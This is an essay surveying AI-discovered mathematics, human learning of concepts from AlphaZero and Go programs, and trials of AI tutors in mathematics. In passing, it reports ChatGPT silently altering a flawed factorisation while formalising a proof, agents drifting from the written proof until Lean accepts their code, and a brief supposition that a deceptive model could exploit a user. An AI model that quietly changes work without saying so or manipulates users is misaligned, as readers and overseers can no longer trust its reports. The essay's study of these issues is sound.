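In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, meaning that if we write it as a power of n, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with sets of points for which the exponent stays above a fixed number greater than 1. Alon, Bloom and colleagues rewrote the proof in a few pages and added comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

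The Gaussian integers form a square grid. Two of them are √65 apart when their difference has norm 65. Since 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², there are 16 such differences, counting signs and order, so most points in a large grid have 16 others at this distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance 1. Instead of 65, Erdős's own construction uses numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in many more ways.

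The model used other number systems, of higher and higher degree. The degree is how many whole numbers it takes to specify one member of the system, so it is 2 for the Gaussian integers. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), Tao compares the two approaches with a rough calculation. Suppose the distance comes from multiplying t primes of size about T, in a system of degree D. Then, very roughly,

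number of points: n ≈ T^(Dt/2)
partners of each point: 2^(Dt/2) = n^(ln 2 / ln T)

The number of pairs is therefore about n^(1 + ln 2 / ln T), and we can make n large by increasing either t or D. Erdős kept D at 2 and used more primes, but this requires larger primes, so T grows and the exponent falls towards 1. The model kept the primes fixed and increased D, so T and the exponent stay the same.

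Complications make the true gain much smaller. The version in Alon and colleagues' paper has an exponent that exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. By July people had raised that excess to 0.036, with help from AI. Tao also included a third construction, from Anthropic's model Mythos, in which t and D grow together. It needs less number theory, and he can easily imagine someone finding it first and then refining it into OpenAI's.

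The comments explain why people had missed the idea. Will Sawin shows that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single system gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of increasing the degree, but he describes that as a very scary thing to do that often doesn't work out. After reading the model's proof, Sawin saw how to simplify it by using a single prime.

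Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof, he suggests three hints: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and, on Sawin's advice, try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin thought an expert might still need more, but these hints convey much of the plan. They would mean little to someone who has never met a number system beyond the Gaussian integers.

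Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about geometry, and answered a "moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory can contribute more to geometric problems of this kind than they suspected, but it introduces no new geometric tools. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues have since used the idea of increasing the degree in another paper.

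### Verify, simplify and clarify

People who publish a machine's proof sometimes work through it first. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists have known since the 1990s how to achieve this with random choices, but had not known how to do it without them. In his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They describe their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a related problem, cited their paper the same month.

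These successes may not predict how quickly people will understand the Riemann proof, because the Jacobian, HRT and Erdős results are all counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, which reports on a blog post by Gowers, points out that a proof has to cover every case, whereas a counterexample is a single object. People can study one explicit object in detail, as Tao did. Length matters too. Victor Wang, one of Alon and Bloom's co-authors, thinks people might have been less willing to check the Erdős argument if it had been a bit longer.

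### When the written proof is not the checked one

In September OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents found it in 88 hours, and a Lean version took another 17 hours. Readers could reasonably assume that Lean had checked the arguments in the written paper.

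Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a written proof can be wrong even when Lean accepts a translation of it. They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof of a true statement, that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The written proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT replaced it with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, so the Lean proof was correct but the error in the written proof remained.

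In OpenAI's work they found two places where the paper and the code differ:

- Lemma 8.6 of the paper controls the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in Lean needs m + 5, so it proves less than the paper asserts.
- A later bound on the effect of pressure takes a different form in Lean, and the argument for it is also different.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how agents translate proofs, and don't say that the paper is wrong. An agent uses the text as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. The process doesn't reward staying close to the text, and if the text contains an error, the agent has to depart from it. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't settle the matter, because someone would have to check that translation too.

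Nothing in the text between the assumptions and the conclusion is guaranteed, which matters to a reader who wants to learn from it but not to one who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Somebody who learned the false factorisation would calculate p(0) as −1 instead of 1. A mathematician who uses Lemma 8.6 for another problem is relying on the paper's own argument for four extra derivatives. That argument is only a few lines long, so a specialist can check it, but other parts of the paper will take much more work.

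Readers of ordinary papers have never had such a guarantee either, but those papers usually have an author who understands the argument and can answer questions about it. Their readers also don't think a computer has checked every line, so they don't read less carefully for that reason.

### Asking authors to explain

Tao now suggests that authors publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to earlier work. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter habit of Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist. When Hairer uses AI, he looks for faults in the argument, traces where its ideas came from, and rewrites it in his own words.

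STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted something close to Tao's rule for 2027. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may still use AI, and so may reviewers.

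A video is a weaker test than the talk Tao described at Stanford, where the speaker takes questions. An author could recite a script that a model wrote, just as a student can recite the Gaussian proof from memory. The rule will probably stop people from submitting work they can't follow at all, but a video can't show whether they could adapt the proof or say where it would fail.

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, addressed the companies that build the models. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Gamburd reports that several thousand other people have signed it.

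### Understanding, jobs and credit

Some researchers think this debate confuses the loss of understanding with other losses. The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) calls the anxiety about AI legitimate but "attached to the wrong loss". In his view, the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and theorems and proofs are what the work leaves behind. Mathematicians may lose prizes and jobs if AI proves theorems before they do, but they can still understand mathematics.

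In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a discussion on a computer science mailing list, one contributor thinks it is fine to submit a paper containing a co-author's proof that one doesn't understand, if one trusts the co-author. Current rules forbid this when the co-author is an AI system. The submitter understands equally little in both cases, so the rules must also have another purpose, such as ensuring that a person takes responsibility.

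The first case satisfies Tao's rule because the human co-author could give the talk. But if an AI system could give an excellent talk and answer every question, the rule would still bar the paper unless the human authors could do the same. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 is explicit about this second aim, and Tao quotes its text as reserving credit and responsibility for humans. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes the long debates behind the text.

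But credit and understanding are hard to separate completely, because credit affects who bothers to explain a proof. In his Stanford talk, Tao imagined a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups that was a million lines of tangled code with no explanation. It would be better than nothing, but few people would volunteer to write a well-organised version, since they could no longer be first. In October, Axiom announced a formal proof of more than 40 million lines.

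Competition can also interrupt work that would have produced understanding. Gamburd reports that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour, later proved false, that others had solved two famous problems. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao says a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project has reached its potential. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. If they do, others will be less able to learn from those ideas.

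## Have people learned concepts that a machine found first?

When Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample, he had an explicit object to study and supplied most of the ideas himself. It is harder to show that people have learned an idea from a machine. Someone would have to find the idea in the machine, check that people lacked it, and test whether they could use it. Chess is a good test case because programs play far better than people, and millions of recorded games show how people play.

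DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

### Finding a concept inside a network

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each number in z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, v is a direction, and the score measures how far the position lies along it.

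To find such directions without deciding beforehand what to look for, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from the same search. They looked for the weights with the smallest total size that satisfy

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. Keeping the total size small makes most of the weights zero. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, the inequality is the other way round.

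Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and they were (2, 5, 1) in the preferred continuation and (2, 3, 4) in a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would give the preferred continuation the higher score, 5 against 3, but so would (0, 0, −1), with scores of −1 and −4. If another bad continuation gives (1, 7, 3), the first set of weights fails because it scores that continuation 7, above the preferred one's 5, while the second set still works. The real layers had 16,384 numbers each, so the researchers used many comparisons, with bad continuations that branched off at different points.

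Most directions found this way are familiar ideas or apply to just one position. To find the others, the researchers did three things:

1. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Concepts that explain the difference are probably ones that AlphaZero learned late.
2. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one in positions showing the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
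3. They collected the main patterns of activity that AlphaZero's own games produced in the network, and those that grandmasters' games produced. They kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct it more accurately from the first set. This eliminated another 27.1%.

Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the second step and 17 or 18 would pass the third. The last test only roughly measures what people know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom comes up in grandmasters' games.

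For each remaining concept, the researchers looked for additional positions in which the concept's score was higher along AlphaZero's continuation than along a worse one. They turned these positions into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

### Four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The experiment had three phases:

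1. The players solved four puzzles for each concept, without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random.

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
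| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, but the counts give 9 points.) Together the players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and only then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally count as a bad trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before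 the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The results suggest that the players could adapt what they had seen, because solving a new puzzle requires more than remembering an old one. One player also explained the purpose of another AlphaZero move, including which squares it protected and which later pawn advance it prepared. Adapting an idea and explaining its purpose are two of the abilities that go with understanding a proof.

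However, the study had no control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without a lesson in between, or had a lesson on unrelated positions. The players may have improved partly because the second phase taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with players who constantly look for unusual ideas. When they taught the student network, they compared concept positions with random ones. The same comparison with people would have helped to show whether learning the concepts caused the improvement. They call the study a proof of concept because it was so small.

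The lessons also contained no words, so the players never saw a name or description of any concept. The researchers later tried to describe some of the concepts, but they warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. This makes it hard to tell whether a player learned the concept in the network or a different idea that led to the same moves.

### A strategy that outlasted the machines

An experiment with a much easier task did have a control group. In Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 1,155 people played a game in which they made ten moves through a network of points and collected a reward or paid a penalty for each move. Most people avoided penalties. Someone who did this could earn 200 points per move, or 2,000 altogether. The best strategy was to accept three penalties of 50 points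 to reach a part of the network where each move earned 400:

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first eight players were programs that had learned the game by trial and error. Later players chose someone from the previous generation, watched that player's moves and copied them before trying the game on their own.

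Only one of the 600 people in the groups without machines discovered the best strategy. In the other groups, people learned it from the programs, and in nine of the 15, people still used it in the last generation, long after the programs were gone. Nobody played the same network twice, so remembering a route was not enough. Between about 30% and 50% of the people in the later generations of these groups also described the strategy in writing, although they had only seen it used.

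This shows more clearly than the chess study that people can learn a machine's strategy and pass it on. But this strategy is simple enough to state in a sentence. In pilot experiments, strategies that needed long and precise sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn and pass on, and many ideas in chess or mathematics may be more like those.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Strong programs that anyone could use followed in 2017, and professionals began to train with them.

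*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. It compared each move with the choice of a strong modern program. If the program's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. The average score changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

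They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. These moves began to come earlier in the game, and they got better. Before AlphaGo they scored about 0.6 points less than other moves, and afterwards about 0.1 points less.

Players could have achieved this by memorising what the programs played, so Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

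- They removed the 40% of moves that matched the program's choice. The remaining moves had improved as well.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every known sequence, but the quality of moves 21 to 50 still rose.
- They looked at replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if someone had played them before 2016. A person who copied one of those games would no longer count as doing something new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

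These tests make it very unlikely that players had only memorised whole openings, but they don't rule out that players had memorised smaller patterns. A player may remember that programs often play a certain move in the corner and use it on a board that no one has seen before. This could improve the player's results even if they don't know why the move is good or when it is bad. The study also can't separate the effect of the programs from other changes in how professionals trained at the time.

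An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), investigated what players learned from, using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. AlphaGo had shown people only its moves. From October 2017, free programs also showed how they rated each option and how they expected the game to continue. The professionals improved after these programs appeared, but not after AlphaGo. The researchers conclude that seeing a program's reasoning matters for learning. But players could now also use a program to analyse any position as often as they liked, and this may have helped just as much.

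The changes look smaller over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared. Players had changed their openings far more in the early 20th century. These results are compatible with the earlier findings, because players can find new sequences within an old family. They also suggest that people had already discovered much of what the programs knew about openings. Programs that learned without any human games arrived at many of the same ones.

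Players may have learned something more general about handling a complicated board. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of a position depend on one another. When this measure is high, one move can affect several groups of stones at once. Professionals since 2016 have kept it higher than their predecessors did, and closer to the level of strong programs. General improvement doesn't explain this, since better amateurs have lower values than weaker ones.

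The data don't fully support the paper's title. The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of programs had appeared by then, but those programs were still much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. Something else may have started the trend, and AlphaGo may have strengthened it.

### Where to look in mathematics

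In mathematics, networks have helped people find new concepts, although the networks did not necessarily have these concepts themselves. The best-known case comes from knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it with numbers that don't change when the loop bends. Some of these numbers, such as the signature (a whole number), come from algebra, and others come from geometry. Thurston showed that the space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, which lets mathematicians measure its volume and other properties.

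In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It did far better than chance, so the two had to be connected. They then calculated how much the network's answer changed when each measurement changed slightly. The three measurements that mattered much more than the rest all described the surface of a thin tube around the knot.

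Juhász and Lackenby combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope. To find it, you draw a circle around the tube, leave the circle at a right angle, and go straight along the surface until you reach it again. Your path amounts to one trip along the knot minus some number of turns around the tube. That number is the slope, and it is usually close to twice the signature.

They first conjectured that the difference between the two is never much larger than the volume, but they found counterexamples. They then proved a corrected version:

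|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here c is a fixed number, and r is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. For the figure-eight knot, the signature and the slope are both 0.

The network had shown them which measurements to look at, but not how to combine them or why the relation holds. Nobody decoded its method the way Nanda and colleagues decoded that of a network that did clock arithmetic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that deep learning had played only a small part and that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. Even if he is right, people gained a concept and a theorem from studying how a program made its predictions, though it would be misleading to say that the network taught them the natural slope.

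A second case involves elliptic curves, which have equations of the kind Stepanov studied, such as y² = x³ + 1. For each prime p, let a(p) be p minus the number of solutions modulo p. The curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that simple machine-learning programs could predict the rank well from the values of a(p), but it wasn't clear how the programs did it.

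Alexey Pozdnyakov, a student working with them, averaged a(p) over many curves with the same rank and plotted the averages for successive primes. The averages rose and fell in regular waves, which the group named murmurations, after the patterns that flocks of starlings make. Number theorists could have drawn this plot decades earlier, since it requires only averages, but had no particular reason to.

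People have since explained part of the pattern. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for similar waves in a large family of modular forms. Elliptic curves correspond to a small part of that family. In 2025 Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland conjectured the first explicit formula for the waves in a family of elliptic curves. They supported it with a theorem about a related average and a close match with the data.

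In both cases, people learned from a program's success that there was something to find, and then formed the concept themselves. The 2026 disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances is closer to the chess experiment, because the model's proof contained the new idea and people later reused it.

### Looking for the words

Schut and colleagues deliberately did not describe the concepts in words. They argue that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

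Chess networks contain some concepts that people already have names for. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human concepts in the program, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or may just store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

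Descriptions in ordinary words can still help. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had a language model describe a chess program's plans for 30 puzzles and gave the descriptions to 30 students. The researchers scored the final positions by the estimated chance of winning. The students averaged 0.44 without help, 0.51 with the model's descriptions and 0.53 with descriptions from a chess book. Perfect play would have scored 0.72. When the researchers tested only the opponent's expected replies, the model's descriptions did better than the book's. The model seems to have explained the main plan well and the alternatives less well.

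The students had the descriptions in front of them while they played, so the study doesn't show that they learned anything lasting. The study also suggests that naming a concept isn't enough. Another copy of the language model did no better on puzzles with only a list of the relevant concepts than with no help, but a description of the plan improved its score considerably.

Language models may also give reasons that apply to very few positions. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked models why a program preferred one move to another, then checked whether the reasons separated good from bad among positions the models had not seen. One reason was that Black had a pawn on a certain square, which was true of the good positions the model had been shown but also of very similar bad ones. The model Fable 5 scored 3.1% on this test, and 29.6% when it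 first had to build a collection of ideas and test each one on 200,000 positions.

Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and chose the second kind 60% of the time. With so few players, this preference could be due to chance. It also doesn't show which explanations would make them play better, or whether either kind describes how the chess program works.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and machines should add new words to their shared vocabulary. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. To add a word, a training program creates a new list and adjusts only those numbers until the word has the intended effect. The word can stand for a human concept that the model handles badly, such as a particular length of answer, or for a machine concept, such as whatever the model rates as a good answer.

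Their early experiments produced words that controlled the length and variety of a model's answers. In later work with Oyvind Tafjord, they asked models to explain the new words and tested each explanation by giving it to a model in place of the word. Some explanations worked. Others contained words that seemed unrelated to the concept but had the same effect on the model.

A new word for a machine's concept makes it easier for people to tell a model what they want, but it is harder for the model to teach people the concept. Somebody who can use the word to get a certain kind of answer may still not know what those answers have in common. The word "group" is useful to mathematicians because they know examples, theorems and ways to use them, and people have none of this knowledge when they first learn a word for a machine's concept.

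*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes conversations in which a model works out what the user knows and helps the user understand the model equally well. To teach a chess concept, for instance, the model could give examples and write quizzes to find out what the user has missed. The user would then have to predict whether the concept applies to new positions.

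The result depends on the person as well as the model, so it is hard to evaluate the method separately from the people who use it. A deceptive model could also exploit what it had learned about the user. Recognising a concept is easier than using it, as the potemkin results showed for language models. The grandmasters faced the harder test, because they had to find the right move. Schut and colleagues suggest making their own experiment more like a conversation, by letting players try their preferred moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

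## Do students who learn from AI understand the mathematics?

Far more people use AI to learn school algebra than to learn AlphaZero's chess concepts, so researchers have been able to run much larger experiments on algebra learning. The results depend on how researchers measure understanding. A student who hands in correct homework may have copied it from a chatbot, and one who says the chatbot made everything clear may be wrong.

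### Questions about a proof

Even students majoring in mathematics find it very difficult to learn by studying the proofs in lectures and textbooks, according to Mejia Ramos's *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level*, yet university courses assume that students learn this way. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) proposes several kinds of question for finding out what a student has understood from a proof. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) lists seven kinds, three about individual statements and four about the proof as a whole.

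We can try them on a short proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do.

> Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and let P be their product. Let M = 4P − 1, which also leaves remainder 3. None of these primes divides M, because each of them divides M + 1. Since M is odd, all its prime factors must then leave remainder 1. But a product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, and M does not.

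| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Which of 13, 15, 19 and 23 are primes of this kind? | 19 and 23 |
| Logical framework | Why does the proof start by supposing something false? | To reach a contradiction |
| Justifying a claim | Why can't a prime divide both M and M + 1? | It would also divide their difference, 1 |
| Summary | What is the main idea? | Any finite list of these primes leads to a number with a prime factor of this kind that is not on the list |
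| Structure | What do the last two sentences contribute? | They show that M has a prime factor of this kind |
| Transfer | Prove the same for remainder 5 after division by 6. | Use M = 6P − 1 |
| Examples | What happens if the list is 3, 7 and 11? | M = 923 = 13 × 71, and 71 is new |

A student might get the transfer question right by only changing a 4 to a 6. To prevent this, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest asking why a choice of M is suitable, or why a poor choice would not work. For example, M = 4P + 1 does not work for proving the theorem for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, although it looks like the obvious choice. If 5 is the only prime on the list, M is 21, and neither of its prime factors, 3 and 7, leaves remainder 1. Mathematicians also told the researchers that understanding a proof includes seeing why the obvious approach fails and where the argument stops being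 routine.

These questions are harder than they look. Third-year students at Edinburgh averaged about 75% on a multiple-choice version for their analysis course. But a language model can answer them too, so they test a student's understanding only if the student works without help. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) suggests oral exams with follow-up questions, which an AI system might one day conduct for large classes.

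Most trials of AI tutors use a simpler measure, a transfer test, in which students solve new problems without help. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out that tests given straight after a lesson, tests given weeks later and tests on unpractised material support different claims. It concludes that AI tutors can improve learning under some conditions, but that fluent dialogue is not enough.

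### Overrating one's own understanding

Asking students whether they understand is quicker, but they often overestimate how much they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard experiment, by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

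Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them, and called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. Students may well overrate their understanding of why a theorem is true, too, since that seems more like knowing how a zip works than like knowing the capital of France.

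A chatbot can strengthen the illusion. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, gave 102 university students four questions of the same kind. One group asked a customised version of ChatGPT, which replied with explanations the researchers had prepared. Another group read the same explanations on a screen, and a third got no explanations. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their own explanations, and then rated them.

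The ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by about half a point more than among students who had read the same texts and 0.9 points more than among those who had read nothing. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations, and *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a longer account of the experiment, adds that these explanations were less accurate. The chatbot group and the text group had read the same words, so the difference between them must come from how they got those words. Perhaps students read less carefully when they can ask again, but the experiment didn't test this, and it didn't involve mathematics.

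### Better practice, worse exams

A trial at a large high school in Turkey shows most clearly how practice scores can mislead. In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*) randomly assigned about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, to three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was very similar in concept to a practice problem.

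During practice, one group had only the textbook and their notes. The second could also use a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third a version that gave hints. One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot had instructions to tutor students but also to follow their requests, so it usually gave the solution when asked.

The hint version had the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and teachers' notes on common mistakes. It first asked students to show their work. If they had not started, it asked what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If they thought the slope was 2, it pointed out that they had to rearrange the equation before reading off the slope, which is 2/3.

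| Resources during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot as well | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with hints as well | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The scores for the chatbot groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.)

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam drop was 5.4 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. The hint version more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same as with the textbook.

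Students with the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the hint version thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. However, the mistakes don't seem to be what lowered the exam scores. Students did worse on practice problems where the chatbot tended to use a wrong method, but not clearly worse on the matching exam problems. Slips in arithmetic, which students should find easier to spot, hurt their practice scores about as much as wrong methods did. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were simply copying. The messages support this, since students most often just asked the plain chatbot for the answer. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on school problems, but this makes copying more attractive.

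### Tutors that helped

Two trials from 2025 had more encouraging results. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi report on 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The students answered short units of multiple-choice questions on Eedi's mathematics platform and received help if they got the first question of a unit wrong.

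Some students always got a hint that a person had written in advance for their particular mistake. The others chatted with a tutor, and for each chat the platform randomly chose either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors read every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the student saw it. They approved 76.4% of the messages with no change or a change of one or two characters, and found factual errors in five of 3,617.

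| Result | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| That question or a similar one right eventually | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most for understanding, because each unit built on the one before and students answered its first question without help. Students did better after either kind of tutoring than after the hints. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 points, but the analysis gives a 95% chance that the true difference is between −1.4 and +12.4 points, so the human tutors may have been just as good. The trial tested LearnLM with an expert checking its work, and did not measure how much students remembered a month later.

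Eedi acknowledges that these results do not definitively prove that AI tutoring works. In *Launched*, it announces a second trial with Google DeepMind, involving 1,525 students at ten schools over 12 weeks.

The closest university trial was in physics, at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with classes in which students solve problems together and an instructor gives feedback. Such classes are a stronger comparison than a textbook or a lecture. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, describes 194 students in two groups, each of which took one lesson with the tutor and one in class. Students learned more with the tutor.

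The broadcaster KQED reports that both versions used the same activities. Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for class and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. This makes it less likely that the tutor did better just because it had better material. But the trial covered only two lessons, and the tutor was carefully designed for each one.

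### The evidence from 2026

Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, combine studies on generative AI and mathematics learning, and update their analysis every two months. The November version includes 37 studies. On average, students who used AI outperformed the comparison group by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to put an average student ahead of about 70% of that group. There is a 95% chance that the true average is between 0.32 and 0.72. The effects were larger when AI supplemented a teacher's instruction and when students used it more.

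An average like this can hide large differences between studies. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* does not calculate one because the studies differ so much in their students, comparisons and tests. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes only experiments that compared students on tests taken without AI, and its results are more mixed. In one experiment, students with either of two AI assistants did better on an exercise but learned no more than students without AI.

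*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) followed 148 undergraduates in a discrete mathematics course that taught them to write proofs. Some got an AI tutor earlier than others. The tutor combined a chatbot with a tool that reviewed students' proofs. Students with earlier access did better on homework but not on exams.

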